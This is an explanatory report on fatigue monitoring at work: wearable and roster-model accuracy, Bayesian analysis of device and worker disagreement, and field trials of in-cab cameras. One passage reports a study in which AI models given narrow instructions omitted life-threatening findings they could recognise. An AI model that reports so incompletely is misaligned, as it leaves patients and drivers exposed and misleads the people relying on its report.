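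### EEG headbands and other wearables

Some wearables have detected fatigue very well in small laboratory studies. The results below all come from a review by Adão Martins and colleagues, who work at Swiss public research institutes. The review covers papers published up to 2020.

| Signal | People and setting | Reference | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead EEG | 15, simulated night driving | Reaction time | 58% | 73% |
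| EEG and head movement | 50 sleep-deprived people watching a screensaver | Karolinska scale | 88% | 96% |
| EEG and head movement | 6, simulated driving | Observer's rating | 96.5% | 95.6% |
| Skin temperature | 19, simulated driving | Stanford scale | 77.8% | 100% |
| Pulse | 10 and 30, simulated driving | Karolinska scale, with video in one study | 100% | 100% |
| Forehead EEG | 29, outside the laboratory | Karolinska scale | 88.7% | 45.2% |

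The only test in the table from outside the laboratory had about the same sensitivity as some of the others but by far the lowest specificity, wrongly flagging more than half of the cases in which people were alert. One study cannot establish how much performance drops at work, but a drop is likely because people at work walk about, talk and sweat, which can disturb the signals. Few of the reviewed studies checked for bad data.

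Accuracy fell from the perfect score for pulse when the researchers tested their models on people from a different dataset, even if both datasets covered the same age group. Theirs was the only one of the 60 papers that measured performance on independent data. The others may have overstated how well their models would work on a new employee.

The low sensitivity in the first row also matters because reaction time is the reference closest to what a supervisor cares about. A headband might be better at detecting how sleepy people feel than how slowly they respond. This is only a guess, because the six rows differ in many ways and another EEG study in the review reported good predictions of reaction time.

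Of the 59 studies behind the 60 papers, 54 took place in laboratories. They had 14 participants on average, and the reviewers judged most to be at high risk of bias. In a test of ten tired people, a device that detects nine has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, but one more miss would lower it to 80 per cent.

The more recent trial by Wang and colleagues, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, used no artificial tasks. But the participants were students and staff of a sports faculty who trained daily, slept enough every night and avoided caffeine, so much of their fatigue was presumably physical. The 83.3 per cent accuracy may therefore not apply to a miner on a fifth night shift. The researchers had also built the monitor they were testing.

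### Why a roster model's average cannot clear one person

Roster models have a different weakness. They give the same score to any two people who work the same hours. Suppose that drivers on a certain shift would rate themselves 5 on the Karolinska scale on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about nine drivers in 100 would be at 7 or above. These numbers are invented, but any realistic spread would put some drivers well above the average. Even if the model predicted the average exactly, it would give those drivers the same reassuring score as everyone else.

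Adão Martins and colleagues conclude that roster models cannot predict fatigue in individuals, because people differ in how much sleep they need, in their body clocks and in how they respond to fatigue. When a driver says "I am exhausted", the supervisor learns something about how fatigued that driver probably is compared with the others.

If a new roster raises the average score from 5 to 6, the share of drivers at 7 or above rises from about 9 to 25 per cent, so the higher average gives a planner good reason to reject the roster.

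### FAID and railway accidents

The US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) sponsored a test of FAID, the roster model common in Australian rail, on American accident records. *Procedures for Validation and Calibration of Human Fatigue Models* (Tabak and Raslear, 2010) covers 1,336 accidents. Railways had attributed 366 of them to human factors and 970 to other causes, such as track or equipment failure. Raslear worked for the FRA, and a contractor, QinetiQ North America, carried out the study.

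For each band of FAID scores, they calculated a risk ratio:

risk ratio = share of all accidents in the band ÷ share of all working time in the band

A ratio above 1 means the band has more than its share of accidents. If FAID measures fatigue, the ratio for human-factors accidents should rise with the score, but the ratio for accidents caused by broken rails should not.

FAID passed narrowly. With six bands, a correlation had to exceed 0.811 to be statistically significant. The correlation between score and risk was 0.82 for human-factors accidents and 0.77 for the others, so only the first was significant. But the two correlations are hardly different. On the fitted lines, as the score rose from 40 to 120, the risk of human-factors accidents rose by about 22 per cent and the risk of other accidents by about 31 per cent. Perhaps tired crews contributed to accidents that railways blamed on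 equipment, or perhaps the score also reflects something else about night work. Either way, this is weak evidence that FAID specifically measures fatigue.

Tabak and Raslear then looked for the score at which work becomes unsafe. They could not find one in the accident data, because at no level was the risk of human-factors accidents significantly above chance. They instead borrowed a threshold from another model, FAST, which the FRA had already accepted. This gave a FAID limit of about 60, well below the 80 that many Australian operators used. (The sleep scientist Steven Hursh invented the model behind FAST and led the study that validated it.)

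The comparison with FAST shows that a score means little for one person on one shift. When the researchers grouped the data into bands, the average scores of the two models matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of −0.99 (negative because a high FAST score means alertness). But scores varied so much within the bands that the researchers considered the match of no practical value for individuals. FRA's labels describe FAST scores of 50 to 60 as extreme fatigue, yet half of the hours in this band had a FAID score of 76 or less. An operator with a FAID limit of 80 would have accepted most of the hours in that band.

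Two reputable models scored the same schedules and gave different results for the same worker at the same hour, so this scatter did not come from differences in how people slept. Real differences in sleep would add to it.

### SAFTE-FAST and pilots' fatigue reports

*Evaluation of a Biomathematical Modeling Software Tool for the Prediction of Risk* (Devine, Choynowski and Hursh, 2025) compared a roster model with pilots' own fatigue reports. The model, SAFTE-FAST, is the current version of the FRA's preferred software and estimates reaction speed as a percentage of a rested person's best. Its Insights tool flags work patterns that repeatedly lead to fatigue. The researchers ran it on one month of short- and medium-haul schedules from a large US airline, then checked which duties had led pilots to file reports.

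For the schedules as originally planned, Insights flagged 33 of the 157 duties with a report, a sensitivity of 21 per cent if the reports are the reference. The odds of a report were about three times as high for flagged duties as for the rest, so the tool had some predictive power. That ratio implies that it also flagged about 8 per cent of the duties without a report.

The other 124 duties with a report had no flag. If the airline had checked each report against Insights and trusted the result, it could have told nearly four out of five of the pilots who filed reports that their schedule was not fatiguing. Such replies, which BALPA has complained about, could therefore be common even when a model works as intended.

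Fatigue reports are an imperfect reference. Many tired pilots never file one, and a pilot may report fatigue caused by illness or a noisy hotel. Devine and colleagues say that SAFTE-FAST cannot predict fatigue from illness, home life, personal choices about sleep or an undiagnosed sleep disorder. The airline also used the software to check schedules in advance. If planners removed the worst duties it found, the remaining reports would be the ones it predicted poorly.

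Insights did much worse on the schedules as actually flown, flagging six of the 235 duties with a report. The researchers suggest that the airline may have responded to reports by shortening or delaying duties, so the final schedule looked less tiring than the one the pilot had complained about. Completed duties were shorter and started later on average, but the data did not include what the airline did after each report. If this explanation is right, an investigator who runs the final schedule through the software could wrongly conclude that the pilot had no reason to complain.

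The study had no external funding, and all three authors are affiliated with the Institutes for Behavior Resources, which sells SAFTE-FAST. Hursh's pay depends partly on sales. The paper's summary emphasises the "good odds" for planned schedules over the 124 unflagged reports. But the authors published both figures, and people with a stake in the product had little reason to exaggerate the number of unflagged reports.

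### Why the absence of an alert is not clearance

No alert means only that the device has not detected the sign it measures. An eyelid camera that works perfectly may still give no alert when a driver's eyes are open but the driver is feverish, drowsy from a new medicine or too slow to brake.

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested a related problem in AI models that read text and images. Shin wrote 64 radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and a separate life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked to report everything significant, four models mentioned the dangerous finding nearly every time. They mentioned it in only 8 to 53 per cent of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and in none when told to report only the nodule.

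The models' answers to the open question show that they could recognise the danger. They also completed the assigned task, the nodule work-up, in 91 per cent of cases, so a buyer who tested only that task would have rated them highly. The omissions were less severe in driving scenarios, where the unmentioned hazards were more obvious.

More capable models did not reliably do better. In a smaller test of three flagship models in June 2026, GPT-5's answers never included the dangerous finding under the narrow instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rarely did. Claude Opus 4.8's answers included it in 83 to 96 per cent of cases, and one added that the model could not ethically ignore the finding. The problem is therefore avoidable, but a buyer would have to test for it.

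Shin did not test fatigue monitors, and the comparison is imperfect because the AI models could have reported what they left out, while a simple eyelid camera cannot report a fever. The argument against treating the absence of an alert as clearance to drive is, if anything, stronger for such a camera, because changing its instructions would not help. The experiment applies more directly to any monitoring centre that uses a general AI model to review cab videos. If asked to check whether the driver's eyes are closed, the model may not mention that the driver is clutching their chest.

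As a second check, Shin gave another AI model the first model's narrow reports and the original case descriptions, and asked what important findings were missing. The second model identified the dangerous finding in all 24 cases. In 24 matched cases without such a finding, it raised three unnecessary alerts, but none reported a nonexistent emergency. A supervisor could ask a similarly open question, such as "Is there any reason you shouldn't drive tonight?", before opening the fatigue software. It is unclear whether tired drivers would answer as fully as the second model did.

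## What error rates imply when device and worker disagree

Sensitivity and specificity describe how a device performs on people whose true state the researchers already know. A supervisor has to work in the other direction, using what the device shows and what the worker says to estimate how likely the worker is to be dangerously tired. That likelihood also depends on the base rate, which is how common dangerous fatigue is among the people tested.

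The figures in this example are illustrative. A mine runs 1,000 shifts, and the worker is dangerously tired on 50 of them. The mine's device flags 80 per cent of tired workers (its sensitivity) and clears 90 per cent of alert ones (its specificity). Self-reports have a sensitivity of 50 per cent and a specificity of 97 per cent, so half of the tired workers say they are too tired, as do 3 per cent of the alert ones. The device's errors and the self-report errors are independent given the worker's true state, so a tired worker is equally likely to report fatigue whether or not the device flags it.

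| Device | Worker | Tired workers | Alert workers | Chance of dangerous fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | "I am tired" | 20 | 3 | 88% |
| Alarm | "I am fine" | 20 | 92 | 18% |
| Silent | "I am tired" | 5 | 26 | 16% |
| Silent | "I am fine" | 5 | 829 | 0.6% |

The device raises 135 alarms, of which 40 are true. Its predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, is about 30 per cent. Most alarms are false because alert workers outnumber tired ones by 19 to 1, so even a 10 per cent error rate among alert workers produces 95 false alarms.

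The device stays silent on the other 865 shifts, and the worker is dangerously tired on ten of them, or about 1.2 per cent. A manager could truthfully say that a silent device is right 99 per cent of the time, but that is an average over all the silent shifts, and the worker felt fine on nearly all of them. Among the 31 workers who report fatigue while the device is silent, the chance of being dangerously tired is 16 per cent, so a manager who quotes the 99 per cent to one of them is ignoring the worker's report.

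### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the chance that somebody is tired once the evidence is in. In words, it is the number of tired people who would produce this evidence, divided by the number of all people who would produce it. In symbols, where T means dangerously tired, A means alert and E is the evidence:

P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) ÷ [P(E | T) × P(T) + P(E | A) × P(A)]

When the device is silent and the worker reports fatigue, P(E | T) is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and P(E | A) is 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.027. The probability that the worker is tired is then 0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.02565), or about 16 per cent.

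Odds make it easier to compare the strength of each piece of evidence. The odds of dangerous fatigue start at 1 to 19. An alarm multiplies them by 8 (80 per cent ÷ 10 per cent), and a worker's report of fatigue multiplies them by about 17 (50 per cent ÷ 3 per cent). Silence from the device divides them by 4.5, while "I am fine" only halves them. Workers miss far more fatigue than the device does, but their reports are stronger evidence than its alarms because only 3 per cent of alert workers in this example report fatigue. A report would be weaker evidence if alert workers claimed fatigue more often.

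The chance that a fatigued worker will produce a particular reading or report is easy to confuse with the chance that a worker who produces it is fatigued. *Drowsiness and Decision Making During Long Drives* (Gaspar and Carney, 2023) compared drivers' ratings of their own drowsiness with an eye-based measure during roughly three hours in a simulator. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which published the study, reports that drivers rated their drowsiness as low on 25 per cent of the occasions when the eye measure was high. When drivers gave a low rating, the eye measure indicated moderate or high drowsiness 75 per cent of the time. The figures differ partly because the second includes moderate drowsiness, and probably also because so many people become drowsy on a long, dull drive.

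### Who can stop a shift

A company needs a rule for combining the device's assessment with the worker's. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes two simple rules from medicine. Under "believe the positive", a patient is diagnosed if either test is positive, and under "believe the negative", only if both are.

| Rule | Tired workers missed | Shifts stopped | Needless stops |
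|---|---|---|---|
| Device alone decides | 10 | 135 | 95 |
| Worker alone decides | 25 | 54 | 29 |
| Either can stop work | 5 | 166 | 121 |
| Both must agree | 30 | 23 | 3 |

Few companies would write down a rule that device and worker must agree before work stops, but some could adopt it without noticing. If a driver can cancel an alarm by saying "I am fine", work stops only when the device alarms and the driver admits to being tired. The mine would then miss 30 tired workers, five more than if it had no device and believed anyone who reported fatigue.

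A mine could also arrive at the same rule by starting with the worker's report. Suppose a worker who reports fatigue has to take a reaction-time test, and the supervisor stands them down only if they fail. Nobody tests the workers who don't report fatigue. Fanshawe and colleagues point out that when a poor first test determines who gets the second, even an excellent second test cannot detect the people the first one missed.

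Drivers could instead be allowed to cancel an alarm only for a checkable reason, such as wearing sunglasses. If sunglasses caused 40 of the 95 false alarms, and drivers were also wearing them during two of the 40 true ones, cancelling those 42 alarms would avoid 40 needless stops and let two tired drivers carry on. Accepting every denial avoids 92 needless stops but lets 20 tired drivers carry on, which is far more tired drivers for each stop avoided.

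### When a stop is worth its cost

Allowing workers as well as the device to stop a shift catches five more tired people and adds 26 needless stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs. Doctors face a similar choice when they are unsure of a diagnosis, and Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model, which *The threshold model revisited* sets out, asks at what probability of disease treating and not treating are equally good. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the answer as a formula:

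threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + benefit ÷ harm)

Here the harm is the cost of stopping an alert worker, and the benefit is the net gain to the company and everyone else from stopping a tired one. If a stop costs $1,000, an accident costs $5 million, and dangerous fatigue adds 1 in 250 to the chance of an accident during the shift, then stopping a tired driver avoids $20,000 of expected accident costs, for a net benefit of $19,000. The threshold for stopping a driver is therefore a 5 per cent chance of dangerous fatigue, or $1,000 ÷ ($1,000 + $19,000).

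At that threshold the supervisor should stop work in both kinds of disagreement, since the chances of fatigue are 16 and 18 per cent. If fatigue adds only 1 in 1,000 to the chance of an accident, the threshold rises to 20 per cent and neither disagreement justifies a stop. So a company cannot decide from these error rates alone whether to stop work when device and worker disagree. But treating the two disagreements differently is hard to defend, because a supervisor who stops drivers over alarms they dispute, yet sends out drivers who report fatigue when the device is silent, is justified only if the threshold lies between 16 and 18 per cent.

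A better device could justify the difference. With a threshold of 5 per cent and everything else unchanged, the supervisor could reasonably trust the absence of an alarm over a worker's report of fatigue if the device's sensitivity were above about 95 per cent.

The threshold also depends on what "stop" means. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria treatment, which doctors may start even when the disease is not very probable, with chemotherapy, for which they want near certainty. A twenty-minute break or a swap to a job on the ground costs much less than a lost shift, so a supervisor should order one on weaker evidence if it reduces the danger. A company that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too high, because a crash also harms the driver and other road users.

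### Changing the assumptions

The table below changes one assumption at a time. The columns for the two rules give tired workers missed, then shifts stopped.

| Assumption | Chance if only the worker reports fatigue | Chance if only the device alarms | Either can stop work | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 16% | 18% | 5; 166 | 30; 23 |
| Only 10% of tired workers report it | 4% | 28% | 9; 162 | 46; 7 |
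| Errors correlated at 0.25 | 16% | 18% | 8; 151 | 28; 38 |
| 10 tired workers in 1,000 | 4% | 4% | 1; 135 | 6; 7 |

If a company punishes reports of fatigue, a driver's denial is almost no evidence against an alarm. The chance that the alarm is correct is 30 per cent before the driver says anything and 28 per cent after the driver says "I am fine". If drivers at such a company could cancel alarms, the system would miss 46 of the 50 tired workers.

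The 4 per cent for a worker who reports fatigue is more doubtful. It rests on the assumption that punishment deters tired workers from reporting fatigue but leaves alert workers just as likely to claim it. If punishment deters both groups equally, so that 0.6 per cent of alert workers report fatigue instead of 3 per cent, the chance returns to 16 per cent. Punishment would still do great damage, because 45 of the 50 tired workers would say nothing.

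Correlated errors are harder to deal with. A driver who has slept badly for weeks may feel fine and keep their eyes open, so the device and the driver both miss the fatigue. Developers can make this more likely by training a device on people's own ratings of their fatigue. Both can also wrongly indicate fatigue, for example if hay fever makes a rested driver feel drowsy and blink slowly. A correlation of 0.25 among both tired and alert workers hardly changes the chances in the table. If it exists only among tired workers, the chance that a worker is tired when they report fatigue and the device finds none falls from 16 to about 9 per cent. At a correlation of 0.5, the highest that these error rates allow among tired workers, no tired worker whom the device missed would report fatigue, so listening to workers would add nothing.

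Fanshawe and colleagues show that assuming independent errors can be misleading. In their data, a single stool test for bowel cancer caught nine of ten cancers, and a second test missed the same one. Sensitivity therefore stayed at 90 per cent, instead of rising to the 99 per cent expected if the errors were independent, while specificity fell from 90 to 86 per cent. Ten cancers are too few for a firm estimate, and a camera and a driver should have less in common than a test and its repeat.

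When fatigue is rarer, an alarm is less likely to be true. With ten tired workers in 1,000 shifts, only about 7 per cent of alarms are true. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made the same point about collision warnings in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate can give mostly false alarms. At a threshold of 5 per cent, a supervisor would no longer stop work in either kind of disagreement.

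If 200 workers in 1,000 are dangerously tired, as might happen late in a bad run of nights, a worker whose device stays silent has a 5 per cent chance of being one of them. If that worker also reports fatigue, the chance rises to 48 per cent. A roster score is probably most useful as a rough guide to how common fatigue is on a given shift, before anyone has heard from the worker. The train driver who had been awake since seven in the morning belonged to a group in which fatigue is more common than the low score suggested.

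The rules rank the same by number of tired workers missed under all of these changes, whatever the degree of correlation. Letting either source stop work can never miss more tired workers than the device alone, and requiring both to agree can never miss fewer than the worse of the two sources. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives limits in the other direction. If both sources must agree, the combined sensitivity is at least the sum of the two sensitivities minus 1, here 30 per cent, so the rule misses between 25 and 35 of the 50 tired workers. If either source can stop work, the share of alert workers stopped is at most the sum of the two false-alarm rates, here 13 per cent, or about 124 people.

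The near-equality of the two disagreements is less robust. It holds at any base rate, because changing the base rate moves both chances together, but it does not hold after a large change in how honestly workers report or how much fatigue the device misses.

### Trying published figures

No study described so far measured both a device and workers' reports to a supervisor against the same independent standard. A second run therefore has to combine different studies, and it can only be a rough check.

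The track study by Anderson and colleagues is the most useful source on self-report because it tested ratings against near-crashes. These occurred in 11 of at most 224 fifteen-minute periods, which is close to the 5 per cent in the example. Several symptoms, such as struggling to keep the eyes open, had a sensitivity of 83 per cent, with false alarms in less than 16 per cent of the periods without a near-crash. For the device, a project report published by Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, describes a heart-rate detector with a sensitivity of 78 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent.

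If the false-alarm rate is 16 per cent and the errors are independent, then in 1,000 such periods the device alone would miss 11 of the 50 dangerous ones and stop the driver in 134. A rule that let either source stop the driver would miss two and stop the driver in 280, while a rule that required both to agree would miss 18 and stop the driver in 48. The chance of a near-crash would be about 6 per cent if only the driver reported symptoms and 8 per cent if only the device alarmed. Both chances are lower than in the invented example but again close together.

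These figures probably overstate how accurately drivers report their own fatigue, because the drivers had no wages at stake and the researchers chose the cut-offs to fit the same few near-crashes. The study's results for lane crossings were much worse, with the best cut-off on the Karolinska scale having a sensitivity of 54 per cent and giving false alarms 31 per cent of the time. If workers' reports of fatigue were that inaccurate, a report would raise the original 1.2 per cent chance after a silent device to only 2 per cent. Lane crossings are a poor test of sleepiness, but the result shows that the argument for believing workers depends heavily on alert people rarely claiming to be tired.

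Error rates also depend on the cut-off the developer chooses. The Swedish detector could reach a sensitivity of 99 per cent, but only at a specificity of 50 per cent, which in the original example would mean 475 false alarms. At a specificity of 97 per cent, its sensitivity fell to 50 per cent. The National Transport Commission's *Heavy Vehicle Driver Fatigue Project*, an Australian truck study, chose a cut-off that kept false alarms low, even though it would miss some drowsiness. That may be sensible, because frequent false alarms encourage people to stop using a device, but it makes the absence of an alarm weaker evidence that a worker is alert. If the Swedish detector were set to 97 per cent specificity, a worker in the example who reported fatigue despite a silent device would have a 31 per cent chance of being dangerously tired.

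New cars in the European Union can have even less sensitive systems. Under the European Commission's rules, a drowsiness warning can pass if its average sensitivity is above 40 per cent, or 35 per cent when the manufacturer tests it on an open road. The acceptance criteria set no minimum specificity. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026), the United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum has since adopted a regulation based on these rules. If the mine's device had a sensitivity of 40 per cent and its other figures stayed the same, it would miss 30 of the 50 tired workers, and a worker who reported fatigue when it gave no warning would have a 37 per cent chance of being dangerously tired.

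## Studies of monitoring systems in daily use

Error rates don't measure how drivers behave once a device is in the cab. Drivers may rest earlier to avoid an alarm, keep driving because they expect the alarm to wake them, or cover the camera. Studies of working fleets capture some of this behavior, but most count alarms and very few count crashes.

### The Australian truck trial

The best evidence of benefit comes from an Australian freight company that used eyelid cameras in its trucks between 2011 and 2015. Michael Fitzharris and colleagues at Monash University analysed records from 342 trucks, covering almost 80 million kilometres. The manufacturer, Seeing Machines, still bases its case for round-the-clock monitoring on the Monash team's 2017 paper, which it summarises in *Importance of real time in cab and external feedback in managing fatigue* (2025).

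At first the cameras recorded silently. The company then switched on the alarm and seat vibration, and later had the monitoring centre alert the company's dispatchers too. Dispatchers could phone the driver, recommend a break or send a replacement. The figures for all three periods include only fatigue events that an analyst had confirmed on video.

| | Cameras silent | Alarm in cab | Alarm in cab and alert to company |
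|---|---|---|---|
| Trips with a fatigue event | 3.74% | 1.3% | 0.18% |
| Fatigue events per 1,000 hours driven | 56 | 17.9 | 1.3 |
| Average length of an event | 2.51 seconds | 2.30 seconds | 2.35 seconds |

After adjustment for hours driven, events fell by 66 per cent with the alarm alone and by 94 per cent when the company was also told about them. The company added trucks during the trial, which could have distorted the comparison, but events fell slightly more in the 16 trucks present in all three periods.

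Events fell partly because a driver who leaves the road after one event cannot have more that night. But the share of trips with at least one event fell just as steeply, so something must have changed before the first alarm. Drivers may have slept more or stopped sooner. The company may have moved its sleepiest drivers to other work. Some drivers may have learnt how to keep the camera from seeing their eyes. The records did not identify drivers or show what dispatchers did after an alert, so the researchers could not tell which of these had happened.

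The researchers also had no crash data. Seeing Machines paid for the research, and one of the four authors became a senior scientist there in 2014. The freight company had an unusually strong safety programme before it bought any cameras, and the paper leaves open whether other companies would do as well.

### Other fleets and a mine

In *Real-time feedback reduces the incidence of fatigue events in heavy vehicle fleets*, Lenné and Fitzharris (2016) followed 49 trucks at three South African long-haul companies for five months. Fatigue events fell by 93 per cent after the alarms were switched on. Drivers and employers began receiving alarms at the same time, so we cannot tell from this result how much the employers' involvement added.

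Neither trial had a comparison group that drove without alarms throughout, but an American field test did. *Assessment of a Drowsy Driver Warning System for Heavy-Vehicle Drivers* (Blanco, Bocanegra and colleagues, 2009) analysed 2.4 million miles of driving by 102 drivers, some of whom received warnings from a prototype eyelid camera. Those drivers were less drowsy than the control group, but the researchers judged drowsiness from eye closure, which the prototype also measured. Drivers who liked the device tended to benefit more, perhaps because they heeded its warnings, or perhaps because they came to like it after it helped them.

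The evidence from mining is weaker. EU-OSHA describes an Australian mine that in 2012 required the operators of 83 haul trucks to wear an EEG headband. Alarms went to control room staff, who intervened, and fatigue incidents reportedly fell to "almost zero". The case study gives no earlier figure, no time period and no definition of an incident. It also relies mostly on the developer's account, so it is weak evidence of how much the headband helped.

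There is little evidence about crashes beyond what managers remember. Higginson, Dawson and Sprajcer (2019), in *Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology Use in the Australian Road Freight Transport Sector*, interviewed 79 people at 12 freight and bus companies for the truck regulator NHVR. Most of the companies used the Guardian system. One manager said that trucks used to run off the road eight to ten times a year and now did so much less often. Another was sure that 15 to 20 of the events recorded in 18 months would have put a truck off the road without the system. At least two companies were paying lower insurance premiums. These accounts are encouraging, but none of the companies had compared drivers with and without the devices.

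### When the device counts its own successes

Retzer, Wong and Cauda (2021), in *The Who, What, How and When of Implementing Fatigue Monitoring*, suggest that employers could measure success by the number and severity of fatigue events that the device identifies. This is cheap and gives results quickly, whereas fatigue crashes are so rare that one company might wait years for a clear trend. The drawback is that a camera also records no fatigue events if the driver has covered it or learnt to avoid triggering it, or if it works badly for that driver's face, so an employer could mistake any of these problems for success.

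A company can partly protect itself by reporting events per hour of usable recording and listing the hours when the camera could not see the driver's eyes. Retzer and colleagues also recommend considering an outside evaluator, who should start before the devices are installed. A baseline is hard to reconstruct later. Several managers told Higginson and colleagues that they could not say whether fatigue events had fallen, because they had not known about these events before they had cameras.

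The European Road Safety Observatory (2021) called new vehicle technologies against fatigue promising but said their overall effects were still unknown. The studies described here leave the technologies' effects on crashes and injuries largely unknown.

### What control-room review adds

Guardian's alarm sounds in the cab at once, but the company is notified only after an analyst has checked the video. In the Australian trial, the analyst checked the driver's eyelids and head position in a three-second clip, along with the truck's speed, location and acceleration, and followed set rules to decide whether the event was real.

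The review mainly removes false alarms. In the invented mine of the previous section, the device raised 135 alarms, of which 40 were true. If analysts rejected 80 of the 95 false alarms and kept all the true ones, 73 per cent of the alarms reaching a supervisor would be true, up from 30 per cent. The analysts would not catch the ten tired workers whom the device missed, because they would receive no clips of them.

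Drivers told Higginson and colleagues that they valued having a person check the video. Analysts apparently forwarded borderline cases instead of dismissing them, which seems sensible when the result is a phone call. But the service works only if the truck has a connection and someone at the company answers. In a trial on Canadian logging trucks, managers didn't hear about an event until the truck was back in mobile range. Some small Australian companies sent night-time alerts to a security firm that worked from a script, or dealt with them the next day.

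### Drivers who expect the device to wake them

As early as 2004, a fatigue consultant named Jackson warned in Commercial Motor's *Expert warns nodding off alarms offer false safety* that drivers would be tempted to use nodding-off alarms to stay on the road longer. One product at the time was an earpiece that buzzed when the wearer's head nodded forward.

Some people do think of the alarm as a backup. One driver told Higginson and colleagues that it was good to know the device would wake you if you fell asleep. A manager was reassured that "if I can't get hold of them the seat will wake them up". But by the time the alarm wakes a driver, the driver has already stopped watching the road. Both were glad of the backup, but neither said that anyone drove further because of it.

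*Behavioural adaptation fatigue warning systems* tested whether a fatigue alarm changes how people drive and rest on a closed track. In the experiment, 32 people made two long overnight drives a week apart and took breaks whenever they liked. Half of them had a working alarm on the second drive. The alarm did not change how long they drove, how many breaks they took or how long the breaks lasted, and it did not make them less tired. So the drivers did not rely on the alarm to drive longer or rest less, but it did not persuade them to rest more. With only 16 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction, and one night is too short for anyone to become complacent.

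The Australian interviews point to a better outcome. Many drivers treated an alarm as a professional failure and tried to stop before one sounded. Some had learnt their own early signs of tiredness, such as rubbing their eyes or jiggling a foot. If drivers generally respond this way, that could explain why fewer trips in the Australian trial had even a first event. But a driver who is proud of never setting off the alarm also has a reason to cover the camera instead of resting.

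The response to an alarm may be a bigger problem than reliance before one. At most of the 12 companies, a first alarm led to a phone call in which the driver had the final say on whether to carry on. This resembles the rule that work stops only if device and driver agree, which missed the most tired workers in the previous section's example. Companies became stricter with repeated alarms, and none let a driver continue after a third without a chance to sleep. Before that, the usual remedy was a break of 15 to 30 minutes. No company could give evidence for that length, and the track experiment found that 30-minute breaks did not reduce drowsiness. If a driver and a supervisor both think a short break has solved the problem, they may be more confident than they were before the alarm.

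### Supervisors and the quiet screen

A supervisor learns very little when a camera raises no alarm, because nearly every shift passes without one. *Fatigue among heavy vehicle drivers* covers more than 140,000 shifts at four companies that used Guardian. The cameras detected 2,290 fatigue events, or about one for every 61 shifts. A supervisor who took the absence of an alarm as proof that a driver was fit would almost never see evidence to the contrary.

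Higginson and colleagues looked for this kind of over-reliance, expecting to find companies that in effect told drivers to keep going because the device had not flagged them. They found none. All 12 companies gave drivers an absolute right to stop when they felt too tired, whatever the device showed, and drivers confirmed this in private as well as in public.

This is the best evidence against the idea that monitoring leads managers to overrule tired drivers, but the sample was favourable. The companies had volunteered, the regulator chose among them, and the interviews took place at their own depots. A company that pressured tired drivers would have had little reason to apply. Most of the companies chosen had used the devices for less than two years, and several were still running trials.

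The type of system may matter too. The disputed cases from Australian railways involved roster scores, which are available before a shift and already used by planners to approve work. A camera produces no readings until the driver is on the road, so it is harder to use as a reason to refuse a request to go home before the shift. Its readings could still be used to refuse a driver who wants to stop halfway.

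The interviews are less reassuring about missed fatigue. The report states that most participants were not really aware that the device could miss a tired driver, but shortly afterwards states that they all expressed concern about it. Participants may not have thought about misses until the interviewers raised the subject, and then agreed that they were a risk. Most of the managers said they slept better for having the technology, and one called it peace of mind for $100 a month. Some of that peace of mind may be justified, but part of it probably comes from treating a lack of alerts as stronger evidence that drivers are alert than it is.

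None of the results described here include a count of conversations between supervisors and drivers, so it is unclear whether supervisors talk to drivers less once the cameras are in. Alarms clearly led to more phone calls with the drivers who set them off. The other drivers may have had fewer conversations with supervisors. They make up nearly everyone on a given night and would include any tired driver the camera missed.

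### False alarms, tampering and fear of discipline

The evidence that people ignore or resist these systems is more direct. In *Evaluation of Seeing Machines*, Shetty and Kohorst (2019) tested Guardian on seven drivers of logging trucks in British Columbia, with four weeks of silent recording followed by four weeks with alarms. During the second period, the system gave drivers 88 fatigue alarms, and the manufacturer's analysts judged one of them to be real.

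Analysts reclassified the other 87 alarms as distraction, meaning the driver was looking away from the road, so they were not all pointless. But the driver had felt the seat shake and heard a fatigue alarm while wide awake. Two of the trucks produced 84 of these false alarms, so a fleet average would have hidden that the system was bad for those drivers but tolerable for the rest. The drivers worked only day shifts, when real fatigue was rare, and they often glanced at scales and radios inside the cab. A fleet driving on a highway at night would probably have a better ratio of real to false alarms. Managers and drivers in the Australian interviews also said the second generation of the device raised fewer false alarms than the first.

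For *The Experience and Management of Fatigue* (2020), Drews, Rogers and colleagues held eight focus groups with haul-truck operators at two American mines. Operators called one system, an EEG cap, the "joke cap". One described feeling fully alert while it showed level 4, its warning of high fatigue. Another forgot to take the cap off, slept for 20 minutes and woke to find that it had never sounded. Operators also complained of flat batteries and lost connections, either of which could explain the missed alarm, but the effect on trust would be the same.

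The mines also used an eyelid camera, and its false alarms changed how people drove. Operators said that glancing at the side mirrors could set it off, so they avoided looking at them. This is worse than ignoring the alarm, because discouraging the driver of a huge truck from checking what is beside it may create a danger that would not show up in counts of fatigue events.

Focus group volunteers may be unusually unhappy or talkative, and Drews and colleagues acknowledge that such groups attract engaged, articulate people. The results therefore cannot show how common these complaints are, but they do give reason to doubt that drivers behave normally when a camera is monitoring them.

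Fear of punishment gives workers another reason to defeat the device. People in the industry call it "get tired and get fired", according to EU-OSHA, and some workers refuse the headband or wear it incorrectly. The headband's developer encourages employers to promise in writing not to use the readings against workers. At the American mines, many operators did not know when a recorded event could lead to discipline, so they relied on stories about colleagues.

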